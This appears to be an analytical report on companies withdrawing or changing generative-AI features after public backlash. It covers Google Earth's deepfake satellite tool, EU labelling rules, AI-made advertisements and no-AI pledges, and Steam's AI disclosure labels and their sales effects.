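Google added its image generator, Nano Banana 2, to the web version of Google Earth worldwide on 30 July. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026), a product manager, invited people to zoom in on a place and "type whatever you want to see". The examples were pleasant scenes, such as Pompeii before the eruption or a shopping district on an empty lot in Tokyo. The tool altered a copy of the user's current map view as requested, and the user could then refine the result.

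Within hours, people had made realistic pictures of nonexistent disasters and military sites. Many of them, including reporters and researchers, did so to show how easy it was. Google had said that it blocked harmful topics. But Henk van Ess, a specialist in online research, tried several sensitive subjects and told NPR that the tool refused none of them (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*).

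The critics were particularly concerned about Google Earth because investigators use it to check whether a photo or video shows the place and event it is said to show. Jake Godin of Bellingcat, which investigates such material, told NPR that satellite imagery had been "kind of a safe bet" because it was hard to fake. Van Ess objected that Google was now letting people make fakes in the same tool investigators use to check pictures. This societal worry is a more specific form of the common wish to tell AI pictures from real ones.

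Google removed the tool on 31 July, saying that people "uniquely trust" Google Earth and that some of the pictures appeared to break its rules. It also pointed out that the pictures had never appeared in the main Google Earth view for others to see, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). That is a fair point about Google Earth itself, but critics mainly feared what would happen on social media. Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)* told users that they couldn't download the pictures or share them elsewhere, which did nothing to stop screenshots.

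### Why a watermark wasn't enough

Every picture carried SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, which software can detect. Google suggested that anyone unsure about a picture could check it with its Gemini app or image search. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) objects that this leaves the checking to viewers, few of whom will do it. If 100,000 people see a fake and one in a hundred checks it, even a perfect detector leaves 99,000 of them uninformed. Some of the other thousand may post corrections, but Godin thinks corrections spread more slowly than the original falsehood.

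The detector also seems to have been unreliable. BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* reports that van Ess ran some of the pictures through a Google checking tool, which found no watermark. According to The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch*, SynthID is designed to survive screenshots and compression, so it isn't clear why the check failed.

Google's instructions promised a visible label, but Hong (2026) writes in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* that the pictures had only digital watermarks. A visible label would have helped casual viewers more. Even if the pictures did have one, people can often crop it out of a screenshot. Labels may also be less effective than hoped. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Hong that ordinary disclaimers often fail to stop people following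 harmful advice from chatbots, though people may treat pictures differently.

Watermarks help least when someone calls a genuine picture fake. Van Ess argued that an official confronted with real evidence of an atrocity can now dismiss it as AI, as long as people know that such a tool exists. Finding no watermark wouldn't refute the official, because the picture could have come from another company's generator. But if van Ess is right, withdrawing the tool can't undo this harm either, because people already know that such pictures can be made.

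Fake pictures of damage at a US base in Bahrain, apparently made with Google Earth images and Google's AI, had circulated months before Google released the tool. Godin complained that Google had made fakes quicker to produce, so they would spread more. This seems right, though nobody has measured how much the tool reduced trust in satellite images in the one day it was available.

Google said it was working on "stronger guardrails" before bringing the tool back. It didn't say what they would be or when they would be ready, and didn't immediately answer when Fortune asked whether the tool would return. Refusing to depict more subjects would prevent the most obvious fakes, but a picture of an ordinary new building can also mislead, depending on where the building appears.

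Google's record suggests that the Google Earth tool could well come back. In February 2024 the company stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. Google spoke of relaunching the feature within weeks but took about six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google renames its AI image generation tool to Imagen 3* (2024). The Google Earth tool's four-month absence is therefore weak evidence that Google has given it up.

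### The EU's labelling duty

The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act began to apply two days after Google withdrew its tool. They distinguish providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, from deployers, which use AI systems in their work. A company outside the EU can be either if people in the EU use what its AI produces. The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The table leaves out a separate rule on systems that read emotions or sort people by their physical traits.

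| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot or similar system | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a generator launched on or after 2 August | Mark text, pictures, sound and video so that software can detect them as AI-made | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a generator launched earlier | The same | 2 December 2026 |
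| Deployer that makes a deep fake | Tell the people who see or hear it | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployer that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Say so, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

The four-month delay came from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the law also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems by more than a year. Among the transparency rules, it postponed only the marking duty, and only for systems already on the market. Companies don't have to mark material in circulation before 2 August, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Breaking the rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

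An invisible watermark can help a provider meet its duty to mark AI-generated content, but it doesn't meet a deployer's duty to tell people that the content is AI-generated. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say people must be able to notice the label without special tools. The guidelines, which aren't binding, also treat realistic pictures of places and events as deep fakes, even if the event never happened. A newspaper that used AI to make a fake satellite image of a burning port would therefore have to label it visibly.

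But the guidelines exempt people acting in a purely personal capacity, including those who post deep fakes on social media. A platform that only hosts a deep fake isn't a deployer, though the European Commission encourages platforms to preserve labels. Professional propagandists would have to label their fakes, but they wouldn't comply. So the law would have done little to stop the fakes that Google's critics feared most.

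It would have done even less for people on Instagram. Viewers can learn from a label that a picture of an actor is artificial, but the label doesn't require anyone to ask her permission or pay her. Laws on privacy and the use of a person's likeness may protect her more, depending on where she lives.

Google and Meta both signed a voluntary code on how to meet the marking duty. Google signed on 24 July, as Massin (2026) announced in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, six days before it launched the Google Earth tool. Meta signed but warned that too many labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land (2026). The signatures show that both companies accepted marking, but they don't explain the withdrawals, because neither dispute was about a missing machine-readable mark.

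### Why they moved in days

Other companies were much slower. Duolingo went on using AI to make courses, and Klarna kept its assistant. After hostile replies to its plans for an "agentic" system, Microsoft took more than four months to promise to remove some Copilot buttons from Windows. Those buttons are a useful comparison with the image features because both were fairly easy to remove.

| Factor | Instagram feature | Google Earth tool | Copilot buttons in Windows |
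|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim or harm | Any adult with a public account | Fakes that anyone could produce, but no particular victim | Clutter |
| Organised critics | A union, a talent agency and privacy groups | Investigators, journalists and a scientists' group | Mostly individual users |
| Legal exposure | Plausible, over privacy and likeness | Probably small | Probably small |
| Easy to detach | Yes | Yes | Yes |
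| Revenue at stake | Probably little | Probably little | Unclear, though Notepad also promoted paid plans |

Meta and Google could probably act within days only because their features were easy to remove. Each company switched off a single function that was at most a few days old, so few people relied on it. Duolingo couldn't do the same, because AI had become part of how it wrote its courses. Being easy to remove can't be enough on its own, though, or Microsoft would have acted sooner.

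Meta and Google also gave up little revenue by withdrawing the features. Everyday use of Muse Image was free, as was Google's tool, so neither can have earned much before it was withdrawn. Klarna, by contrast, credited its assistant with large savings, and a company that would have to give up such savings has a good reason to wait and see whether the anger passes.

Legal risk is a weaker explanation for the speed than the protest. Meta may well have feared lawsuits over people's likenesses, but the law did not change between 7 and 10 July, while the protest did, and neither company mentioned legal risk. Google withdrew its feature faster than Meta, although its critics had an even weaker legal case.

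Organised critics probably influenced Meta's decision more than Google's. SAG-AFTRA and CAA represented famous people and asked for one specific change. SAG-AFTRA also told every Instagram user how to opt out, which would have made the feature less useful as the dispute went on. Google's critics had no union or joint demand, but many were journalists or people journalists often consult, so the story still spread.

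The two image features differ from the slower cases mainly because critics could demonstrate the harm immediately. Anyone could make and post a false satellite picture in a minute, and people with public Instagram accounts could see that Meta had included their accounts. Microsoft's quick decision to make Recall opt-in after researchers exposed its security flaws fits the same pattern.

The new tool threatened Google Earth's reputation, which gave Google another reason to withdraw it quickly. Google Earth is useful because people believe what it shows, and the company's statement began by mentioning that trust.

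These explanations rely on hindsight about two withdrawals, and companies may have kept many features with the same traits. Still, they suggest why worry about jobs seldom makes companies withdraw features so quickly. An illustrator who loses commissions to AI has no screenshot to post, and the company that stopped paying her saves money.

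## Advertisements made with AI, and promises not to use it

Critics of advertisements made with AI often mention jobs, because anyone who sees one sees work that people might otherwise have done. Coca-Cola kept making such advertisements through two years of criticism, while McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew one after three days. Other companies have promised not to use AI, but their promises cover only part of what they do.

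### "Dear Sydney" and what its pre-test missed

Google's advertisement "Dear Sydney", shown during the 2024 Olympics, caused an argument over the role it gave AI in its story. In it, a father asks Google's chatbot, Gemini, to help his young daughter write a letter to her hero, the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Google at first defended the advertisement, saying Gemini could provide "a starting point, thought starter, or early draft", according to Axios' *Google yanks Olympics ad about AI-drafted fan letter* (2024).

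A week after the first showing, with more than half of the Games still to come, Google took the advertisement out of its Olympics rotation. The company said that the advertisement had "tested well before airing" but that it was acting on the feedback (Webster, 2024, *Google scraps its Olympic Gemini ad after viewers revolt*). The advertisement stayed on YouTube with comments turned off.

The critics were mostly not defending paid work, since nobody earns a living from children's fan letters. Shelly Palmer, a media professor, wrote that the father was teaching his daughter "to rely on AI for this critical human skill", according to Fortune (2024). Americans who told Pew why they considered AI risky gave much the same reason, that it weakens human skills and connections. Ellie Bamford, a strategist at the advertising agency VML, objected more broadly. She told Marketing Brew (2024) that the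 ad implied AI could replace or impersonate people and that people had no control over it.

Google didn't say what its pre-test had measured, but another test suggests how it could have missed the problem. System1, a company that sells advertisement testing, showed the film to a panel of the general public after the controversy began. *Google’s Controversial AI Ad* (2024) reports a score of 4.4 out of 5.9, which System1 considers good. Viewers grew steadily happier during the first half, about the girl and her father, and were happiest just before AI came into the story. Anger and sadness then began to appear, though they never dominated, and a single score for the whole film doesn't show that change.

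A pre-test can also miss a backlash because a small share of viewers can start one. Suppose 2% of viewers hate an advertisement. A test panel of 150 would include about three of them, who would barely affect the average. A television audience of 20 million would include 400,000, and if one in a hundred of them posted a complaint, the company would face 4,000 angry posts.

Panel members also usually watch an ad alone, before anyone has argued about it. Someone who found "Dear Sydney" sweet might change her mind after reading Palmer. She could also enjoy the story without wanting her own children to write letters that way, and her answer to a question about how she felt while watching might not show this.

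System1 thinks the anger came from showing AI as a replacement for human effort. It contrasts "Dear Sydney" with an Adobe advertisement in which a little girl uses AI tools to design a fantastical birthday invitation. The Adobe advertisement scored five stars and drew no bad publicity. This explanation is plausible, but the two advertisements differ in other ways, and "Dear Sydney" was shown during the Olympics, when more viewers might object to it.

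### Coca-Cola continued

In 2024 Coca-Cola had three AI studios remake "Holidays Are Coming", its 1995 Christmas advertisement featuring a convoy of red lorries. AI generated the footage, including the people. Many viewers online thought it looked lifeless, and artists objected to the loss of work. Alex Hirsch, who created the animated series *Gravity Falls*, joked that Coca-Cola is red because it is made from the blood of out-of-work artists.

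Coca-Cola used AI again in 2025, for a film that avoided close-ups of people and mostly showed animals, according to SpaceDaily's *Not lovin' it* (2025). This was a sensible response to complaints about quality, since viewers notice errors in human faces more readily than in animals. It did nothing for actors, because a film about animals offers them even less work.

Coca-Cola said that about 100 people worked on the 2025 campaign, roughly as many as on its earlier productions without AI. Five of them were AI specialists who generated and refined more than 70,000 short clips. But the company also said that it used to start such projects a year ahead and could now finish one in about a month. The same number of people can do much less paid work if each is needed for less time, so the headcount doesn't refute Hirsch's criticism. Nor does it show how many of the 100 were artists and how many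 were managers or marketing staff.

Ordinary viewers liked the films much more than the critics did. System1 gave the 2024 version its top score of 5.9. In December 2026 an AI-generated "Holidays Are Coming" came first in its ranking of British Christmas advertisements, narrowly ahead of the supermarkets Morrisons and Sainsbury's, according to Retail Times' *AI takes Christmas crown but human creativity dominates System1 final Christmas rankings* (2026).

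First place is less impressive than it sounds, because nine brands reached the maximum score and the twelfth was only 0.3 stars behind. Christmas advertisements also tend to score well. They averaged 4.3 stars in Britain in 2026, while only about 1% of all the advertisements System1 tests reach five.

Coca-Cola's film was the only one in the top ten made with generative AI. System1 credits its success mostly to decades of consistent advertising and brand familiarity, which seems right, since the lorries and the song were popular long before the AI version. Measuring AI's effect would require making the same advertisement with a human crew, showing each version to similar viewers, and telling only some of them how it was made. Many members of System1's panel may not have known that AI was involved, and experiments usually find lower ratings when people are told. The stars are also a prediction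 based on viewers' emotions, not a record of their purchases.

The high scores make it hard to argue that the general public rejected the films, and make Coca-Cola's next decision more puzzling.

### Coca-Cola's American campaign in 2026

For the 2026 holidays, Coca-Cola made a live-action film for the United States, "Enjoy Joy", with one version for a general audience and another for Hispanic viewers. In *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign*, Kelly (2026) presents this as a change of course after the backlash against the company's AI-generated ads. In *Coca-Cola is desperately trying to avoid another AI Christmas ad backlash*, John (2026) thinks the company has learned its lesson.

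If so, the company learned the lesson for only one brand in one country. The AI-generated lorries were still in the British ranking that December. In October, the company's Fanta brand had released a Halloween advertisement made with AI. Foley (2026) suggested in *Fanta's AI slop Halloween advert is a real horror show* that it might be even worse than the Christmas one.

The timing fits a response to criticism. A company might reasonably care about critics such as journalists, artists and the young Americans whose concern about AI has risen fastest, even if most of a general panel disagreed with them. But advertisers also replace their Christmas films because they want new ones. *Coca-Cola and Hershey focus on human connection for holidays* (Crawford, 2026) links the campaign to growing weariness with AI "slop" and cites research by Spate, a firm that tracks online searches. Spate rates the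 popularity of "AI slop" as low and that of "craft night" and "hosting" as medium, so its data are better evidence that people want company than that they are angry about AI.

A live-action film needs actors and a camera crew, whatever the company's motive for making it. Choosing live action is therefore one of the few product changes in these cases that give some paid work back to the trades AI threatens, though not necessarily to the people who lost it.

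### McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew its film

McDonald's Netherlands released a 45-second Christmas film on 6 December 2025 and removed it three days later, according to eWeek's *McDonald’s Pulls AI Christmas Ad After Mockery Over ‘Creepy’ Holiday Scenes* (2025). Generative AI made all the visuals, in dozens of short clips. The film showed Santa sitting in a traffic jam and a cyclist loaded with presents slipping in the snow, set to a song about "the most terrible time of the year". Its message was that people should hide in a McDonald's until January.

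Melanie Bridge, who runs the production company The Sweetshop Films, defended the film on LinkedIn, saying it had taken far more hours than a traditional shoot: "Ten people, five weeks, full-time." Emlyn Davies, of another production company, replied that a team of ten was tiny compared with a live-action crew and asked about "the humans who would have been in it, the actors, the choir" (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

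They could both be right, because Bridge was answering the charge that AI films take no effort and Davies was asking who gets paid. Ten people working for five weeks do 50 weeks of work. A three-day live shoot with 60 people would take 180 working days, or 36 weeks, not counting preparation and editing. The AI film could therefore need more hours and still pay far fewer people, none of them singers or actors.

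McDonald's blamed the joke and didn't mention AI or jobs. It said it had meant to show the stresses of the season, but noticed from comments and press coverage that for many guests this is "the most wonderful time of the year". One widely shared complaint was that the film was fully AI-generated, looked repulsive and was more cynical about Christmas than the Grinch. McDonald's conceded only the cynicism. It is quite possible that this did bother people most, but it was also the easiest fault to admit, since it left the company free to use AI again.

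No independent test of the Dutch film seems to have been published, so it isn't clear whether ordinary viewers disliked it as much as the people who commented. This weakens the comparison with Coca-Cola. Critics of both companies raised the issue of artists' jobs, so that complaint alone can't explain why Coca-Cola continued and McDonald's stopped. A likelier explanation is that Coca-Cola was remaking an advertisement people had loved for 30 years and had strong test scores, whereas McDonald's had a new film with a sour joke. The Dutch division also lost little by withdrawing it, because a Christmas film has no use after the holidays.

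McDonald's Christmas campaign for 2026 stars Macaulay Culkin, who returns as the boy from *Home Alone*. Fans said it took them back to their childhoods, according to IBTimes UK's *'Feel Like Christmas in 1992'* (2026). McDonald's also ran a *Home Alone* challenge for customers with an AI photo feature, which *Who Ordered the McSlop?* (2026) calls unapologetic.

Some other brands went further towards handmade work that season. Foley (2026), in *2026's best Christmas adverts all have something in common*, names handcrafted animation the winner and includes Levi's, Barbour and Prada among the examples. This is one critic's taste, but it suggests why a company might want to tell customers that people made its advertisements.

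### What the promises cover

The soap brand Dove, the underwear and clothing brand Aerie and the American radio company iHeartMedia have each made a well-known claim that their work is human-made. None of these claims covers all of the company's work.

| Company and date | What it ruled out | What it can still do with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dove, April 2024 | AI images in place of real women in its advertising | Product pictures, translation, planning where advertisements appear |
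| Aerie, October 2025 | AI-generated bodies or people in its marketing | Backgrounds, text, clothing design, customer service |
| iHeartMedia, November 2025 | AI presenters, and music in which synthetic singers pass as human | Scheduling, show preparation, editing, data analysis |

**Dove** made its promise on the 20th anniversary of its "Real Beauty" campaign, which used ordinary women instead of professional models. At the time, its marketing chief described the promise more broadly, as a pledge never to use AI in Dove's communications. Only the broader version protects the work of copywriters and product photographers. Dove's owner, Unilever, has since promoted its use of AI and 3D digital models to replace some product photography. Dove also helped people use AI image generators by publishing a guide to writing prompts that produce more varied pictures of women.

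Aerie's promise extends one it made in 2014, when it stopped retouching photos of its models. Both brands were mainly addressing a worry about daily life, that women compare themselves with bodies that don't exist. Models, photographers and make-up artists may keep work as a result, but neither brand made that its main argument.

iHeartMedia calls its promise "Guaranteed Human" and has its stations repeat the phrase on air. It applies to podcasts as well as radio. The rule on music turns on whether a synthetic singer is passed off as a person, so it doesn't obviously exclude an instrumental track made with AI. Nor does it say how many presenters the company will employ. Radio companies often have one presenter record programmes for several stations, and a listener in each town would still hear a human being.

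### Who checks

No outside body is known to audit any of the three promises. Regulators in many countries can act against misleading advertising under consumer law, but they usually need a complaint or a leak first. Insiders can check Aerie's claim fairly easily, because a photo shoot leaves contracts, invoices and original image files. Checking is much harder for customers, who see only the finished picture. According to Crawford, Spate predicts that shoppers will increasingly question claims of handmade work and that openness about how things are made will become central to trust.

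Certification could help, but the best-known schemes rely heavily on creators' honesty. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. A writer registers a title, declares that a person wrote the text and signs a licence to use the logo. The guild allows minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling. It owns the mark and can take action against writers who misuse it. Another scheme, Not By AI, offers badges to creators who judge that people made at least 90% of their work. Even an honest creator would find that threshold hard to apply, because it isn't clear what percentage of a novel the plot accounts for.

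Software that tries to detect AI writing can't by itself verify that a book was written without AI. Suppose a certifier receives 1,000 books, 50 of them written by AI, and its detector catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the human ones. It would flag 40 AI books and nine or ten human ones, so about a fifth of the flagged books would be human-written, and ten AI books would still be certified. Drafts and dated files are better evidence, but someone has to read them, and a small publisher may not want to pay for that.

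A brand can unknowingly break its promise not to use AI if a freelance retoucher uses an AI tool without telling the brand. Its customers may then feel as betrayed as those in Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's insurance experiment.

### Protection for workers or a cheap selling point?

A sceptic would say that companies promise to avoid AI where they would hardly have used it anyway. Dove had spent 20 years telling women that it showed real bodies, and Aerie more than ten. AI-generated models would have undermined the main thing that set these brands apart from competitors, so they gave up little by ruling them out. iHeartMedia kept AI for tasks that listeners don't hear, where it saves money. The company's record is another reason for suspicion. When it cut hundreds of jobs in early 2020, many of them held by presenters, it described the reorganisation as making use of its investments in technology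 and AI.

The more generous reading is that a promise that is easy to keep today may become much harder to keep later. Competitors had already begun using AI-generated models when Aerie made its promise. In 2025 H&M announced digital copies of 30 real models, with their consent, and Guess ran an advertisement in American *Vogue* with a woman generated by AI. As such pictures get cheaper and better, a brand that has publicly ruled them out will find it embarrassing to start using them. That embarrassment benefits photographers and models, even if the brand made the promise only to increase sales.

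Both readings are partly right, though the second depends on the company keeping its word when using AI would save it a lot of money. So far the promises look mostly like selling points that protect a narrow set of jobs as a side effect. They most help people who appear in the finished product, such as models and presenters, and least help those whose work the audience never notices.

There is little evidence that the promises increase sales. Aerie's announcement was reportedly its most popular Instagram post in a year, but likes don't show that people bought more. Its comparable sales (sales through shops and websites already operating a year earlier) rose by 11% in the quarter that ended on 1 November 2025. However, the promise had been public for only about the last month of that quarter, and new products, prices and other advertising could each explain the rise. iHeartMedia said that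 about nine in ten people in its own research wanted their media to come from real humans. The company has a commercial interest in promoting its human presenters, and its research recorded what people said they wanted, which doesn't show that anyone switched stations.

Employment figures would be more useful, but none of the three companies is known to have published any that isolate the effect of its promise. Aerie could count the days of work it buys from models, photographers and make-up artists, and compare the trend with that of a similar brand that uses AI models. iHeartMedia could publish how many presenters it employs and how many stations each one serves, since it could cut presenters' jobs while keeping its promise that every voice on air is human.

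## Video games on Steam: telling buyers that AI was used

Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, requires developers to tell buyers when a game contains material made with generative AI, whereas Dove, Aerie and iHeartMedia made their promises about AI voluntarily. About two in five games released on Steam in 2026 carry such a statement. Buyers can learn from it roughly what AI made, but not whether anyone lost work as a result. Games with a statement are less likely to sell well, though that may be because many of them have small budgets.

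### What developers have to declare

Valve, the American company that runs Steam, introduced the rule in January 2024, more than two years before the EU's labelling duty applied. Legal concerns had made it wary of games with AI content. It now agreed to release most of them if developers promised that the games contained nothing illegal or infringing, as Kerr (2024) reported in *Valve welcomes AI games onto Steam*. Valve therefore seems to have introduced the rule mainly to manage legal risk. In its instructions, it acknowledges that many artists are "rightfully concerned about exploitation and misuse", but it doesn't mention jobs.

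Valve's *Content Survey* explains the questionnaire that every developer fills in before release. The part on generative AI covers two kinds of content. "Pre-generated" content is anything made with AI tools during development, such as a painting or a song. "Live-generated" content is anything AI makes while the game is running, such as a character's replies to the player. Nobody can check live content in advance, so developers must also describe their safeguards against the AI producing illegal material. Valve doesn't accept live-generated sexual content.

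Valve's staff compare the answers with the game and its store page. They then publish much of the developer's description on that page under the heading "AI Generated Content Disclosure", according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). Some descriptions are reassuring, such as one quoted in PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review*, in which the developer explained that AI had made the logo images on the store page but no art in the game itself.

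The original wording covered "any kind of content (art/code/sound/etc)" that AI tools had helped to create. In January 2026 Valve narrowed it to content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", as GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* reports. The company explained that many development programs now have AI built in, and that efficiency gains from such tools are "not the focus". Developers must still disclose any AI-made artwork, sound, writing or translation, including pictures on the store page. Code helpers are exempt, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules*, so a studio could let AI write half its code without disclosing it.

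In November 2026 Valve told developers that pre-release reviews were taking up to 12 business days, and that its reviewers check whether games disclose AI properly. It also changed its release rules to reduce the backlog. Dent (2026), in *Valve just changed its Steam release rules*, attributes the backlog to a surge in new games, many of them made with AI.

### How many games carry the label

In early December 2026, 18,890 (13.3%) of the 141,649 released games checked for GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* had an AI disclosure. GaugeDB, an independent database, reads the public store pages. It leaves out about 9,400 games whose pages it can't read, such as adult-only games that require a signed-in account. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* gives similar figures from SteamDB, another independent database.

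| Year of release | Share with a disclosure, GaugeDB | Share with a disclosure, SteamDB |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11.2% | 12.0% |
| 2025 | 20.1% | 22.1% |
| 2026, to early December | 41.0% | 41.7% |

The share was higher still in October, when almost exactly half of new games had a disclosure, according to a community analysis described in CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026). Sulka Haro, who runs the studio Mainframe Industries and blogs as fragwyz, had suggested in July in *Three years of AI on Steam* that the share would not pass 50% until 2027 or 2028.

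These figures count declarations, so they miss developers who use AI but don't declare it. They also treat a game with one AI-made poster the same as a game made almost entirely by AI. Some of the increase comes from developers relabelling games that were already on sale.

### Jobs in the games industry

Developers mostly declare using AI for work that people do for a living. Of the 18,364 labelled games in We Love It's *AI Disclosures*, 65.6% used AI for two-dimensional images, 17.2% for music, 17.0% for translation, 13.6% for writing and 9.7% for voices. Only 2.2% used AI to generate content during play.

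Many of these developers would never have hired anyone, so a label doesn't necessarily mean that an illustrator lost a commission. Nobody knows what share would have paid an artist, but if the developers of one in ten of the roughly 12,000 games with AI images would have done so, artists lost about 1,200 commissions.

People who make games have turned against generative AI very quickly. The Game Developers Conference, an annual industry event, surveyed more than 2,300 professionals for its 2026 report, with a margin of error of three points. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, whose first author co-founded a company that sells AI tools to developers, reports that 52% of respondents thought generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry, up from 30% in 2025 and 18% in 2024. Only 7% thought the impact was positive, although 36% used AI tools in their own work.

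Layoffs are an obvious reason for the gloom, but AI doesn't seem to have caused most of them. The industry cut about 8,500 jobs in 2022, 10,500 in 2023, 15,650 in 2024 and 9,200 in 2025. The cuts began before generative AI was good enough to replace many artists or programmers. Among survey respondents affected by layoffs, 6% worked for companies that had cited AI as a reason.

That 6% may be too low if employers play down AI's role. It also measures little of the effect on freelancers, because a studio that stops sending its scripts to a translator hasn't laid anyone off.

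### Clair Obscur loses two prizes

*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, came out in April 2025 to excellent reviews and had sold five million copies by October. In December it won game of the year at The Game Awards, the industry's best-known ceremony. A week later the much smaller Indie Game Awards named it game of the year and best debut, but withdrew both prizes within days. The organisers didn't accept games made with generative AI, and Sandfall had told them it had used none. GamesRadar+'s *Steam games that openly use generative AI earned $660 million this year* reports that they withdrew the prizes after Sandfall confirmed it had used some during development.

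Sandfall had used some AI-made images as placeholders and accidentally left a few in the released game. It replaced them within days of the launch. That was the only known change to the game, and it came about eight months before the game lost the prizes.

There is no sign that players' behaviour changed. Players had spotted the images in the spring, and the game went on selling. That is weak evidence that players didn't mind, because most buyers had probably never heard of the images. The effect of losing the prizes is even harder to isolate. Most of the known sales came earlier, and publicity from The Game Awards probably raised sales that month far more than the Indie Game Awards' decision could have lowered them. A jury, not customers, also punished the studio, and it did so for breaking the entry rules.

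### Larian narrows its plans

In the same month, Larian Studios, the Belgian maker of *Baldur's Gate 3*, drew criticism over an unreleased game. Its chief executive, Swen Vincke, told Bloomberg that staff were using generative AI to explore ideas, fill out presentations, write placeholder text and develop concept art, the early drawings that settle what a game will look like. He said the studio's next game, *Divinity*, would contain nothing made by AI.

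Many players and artists were angry anyway. Some thought concept art was creative work that people should do, and others suspected Larian of replacing its artists. Vincke answered that the studio had 23 concept artists and was hiring more.

In January 2026, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, he said Larian would stop using generative AI for concept art, so that nobody could dispute where the art in *Divinity* came from. The studio would keep trying AI elsewhere to speed up development, and if it ever generated material for a game, it would train the model on data it owned.

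This is one of the clearer cases of a company changing its practice because of a protest. It came within a month, and Vincke gave the argument as the reason. The change protects one group of artists' tasks, though his explanation concerned the origin of the art, not jobs. The studio probably gave up little, because he had already said that AI wasn't making it much more efficient. The game wasn't on sale, so players' buying behaviour provides no evidence either way.

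### Are the labels pointless?

Epic Games chief executive Tim Sweeney, whose company runs a rival to Steam, wrote in November 2025 that game shops have no good reason to label AI use, since almost every future game will be made with AI. In June 2026 he called Valve's requirement irresponsible and said it makes success much harder for developers. But the composer Joris de Man thinks players have a right to know, and the developer Mike Bithell called the case for less-informed customers "a wild stance". The Dispute Index collects these statements.

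A yes-or-no label separates games best when about half of them carry it, which is roughly the case on Steam now. Sweeney is right that the label would be useless for telling games apart if every game had one, but buyers could still read the descriptions to distinguish AI-translated menus from AI-written dialogue. Many descriptions are too short for that. Haro found a median length of 13 words among 400 labelled games that flopped.

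The 2026 wording also weakens Sweeney's argument. AI may well be involved in making nearly every game, but Valve now asks only about what players see, hear and read. A studio can use AI tools extensively without putting any AI-made content in its game. Valve made the change two months after his first complaint but did not link the two.

The same wording is a problem for supporters who want to know whose work they are paying for. If Larian had kept using AI for early concepts and had people paint the final art, *Divinity* would have needed no label. Sandfall's placeholders would have counted only while players could still find them in the game. Both disputes were about how the studios worked, which Valve's rule now mostly excludes. A studio could dismiss its concept artists and have nothing to declare, while the hobbyist who made a logo with AI gets a label even though no one was displaced.

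Workers in the industry seem to want a broader rule. In a GamesIndustry.biz survey, 88.4% of respondents said Valve should make developers declare any use of generative AI, according to PC Gamer's *Major industry survey*. Such a rule would give buyers more information about jobs, but it would also make Sweeney's prediction come true much sooner, because almost every studio would have something to declare.

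Some developers can't tell what the current rule requires, or prefer to be cautious. The store page for a remake of *Tomb Raider* carried an AI disclosure, although its developer, Crystal Dynamics, described the final content as human-crafted. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* points out that, if that is true, the studio didn't need to disclose anything. It still got bad publicity, which gives other developers a reason to disclose as little as they can.

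Players are divided. GamesRadar+'s *Survey finds only 31% of Steam users have a problem with AI* reports that 43% are fine with it. Gamepressure's *Reddit users call for a way to hide Steam games* describes a request from some objectors for a setting that hides labelled games. Such a setting would make the label matter far more to developers, because buyers who used it would never see those games, whereas now they have to scroll down to read a description.

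### Do labelled games sell worse?

Some successful games carry an AI label, including *Arc Raiders*, *Crimson Desert* and *NBA 2K27*, but the typical labelled game does worse than the typical game without one.

Haro checked all 53,597 games released on Steam between July 2023 and July 2026. Steam doesn't publish sales, so he estimated them by assuming about 30 sales per review. He found that, among games launched in the same month, those labelled as using AI were about 55% as likely as the others to reach 100 reviews, or roughly 3,000 sales. The ratio hadn't improved in two years.

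GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* concludes from the same data that games using AI are "just as likely to fail". That is nearly true, but misleading. If 20% of unlabelled games reached 100 reviews, 11% of labelled ones would. The failure rates, 80% and 89%, would look similar, but the unlabelled games would succeed almost twice as often.

The gap doesn't show that the label puts buyers off, because the two groups of games differ in other ways. A developer with no money for an artist is more likely to use AI, and is also less likely to have money for testing or advertising. Suppose buyers ignore the label, and 5% of low-budget games and 25% of well-funded ones reach 100 reviews. If 80% of labelled games are low-budget, compared with 40% of the rest, then 9% of labelled games and 17% of the others will reach 100 reviews. That is a ratio of 53%, very close to the real one.

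Haro's data partly fit this explanation. Among labelled games, 72% of the flops mentioned AI art, compared with 57% of the successes. The successes were three times as likely as the flops to use AI for voices or translation, and a studio that needs voices and several languages is probably making a bigger game.

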